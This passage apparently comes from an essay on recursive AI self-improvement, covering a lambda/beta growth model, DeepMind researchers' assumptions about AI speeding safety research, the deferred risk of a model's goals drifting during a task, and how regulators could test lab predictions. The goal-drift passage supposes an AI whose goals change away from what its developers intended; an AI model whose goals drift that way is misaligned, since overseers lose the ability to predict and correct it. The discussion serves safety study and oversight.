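λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Progress keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1. If β is 1, a ratio of 0.83 means progress slows by 11 percent each time the software doubles in efficiency, while a ratio of 1.2 means it speeds up by 15 percent.

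The best estimate, from computer chess, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data can't rule out 1. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so. Leaving out the compute that experiments need makes the model overestimate growth, while holding the number of chips fixed makes it underestimate growth.

Shah and colleagues expected AI to speed up safety research and other AI research at roughly similar rates, at least at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments. Labs could publish how much of their agents' work goes to safety research and how much to other AI research. OpenAI's published breakdown doesn't show this, because it sorts the work by stage, such as design or analysis.

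DeepMind put off dealing with the possibility that a model might learn so much during a task that its goals changed. Shah and colleagues thought that models were still too poor at learning new things on the spot, and mentioned the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that skill. That reason already looks weaker, because GPT-6 Astra, with the right software, has since nearly solved a later version of the puzzles. This doesn't show that Astra's goals drift, but it is the kind of change Shah and colleagues said they would watch for.

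Smooth progress is probably the easiest assumption for a regulator to test. Before a large training run, a lab could file the scores it expects the new model to reach. Shah and colleagues can accept surprises that are small, rare and confined to one ability, and a regulator would have to put numbers on those limits. It would also need access to the results, because the lab may not publish them. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion when it redacted METR's assessment.
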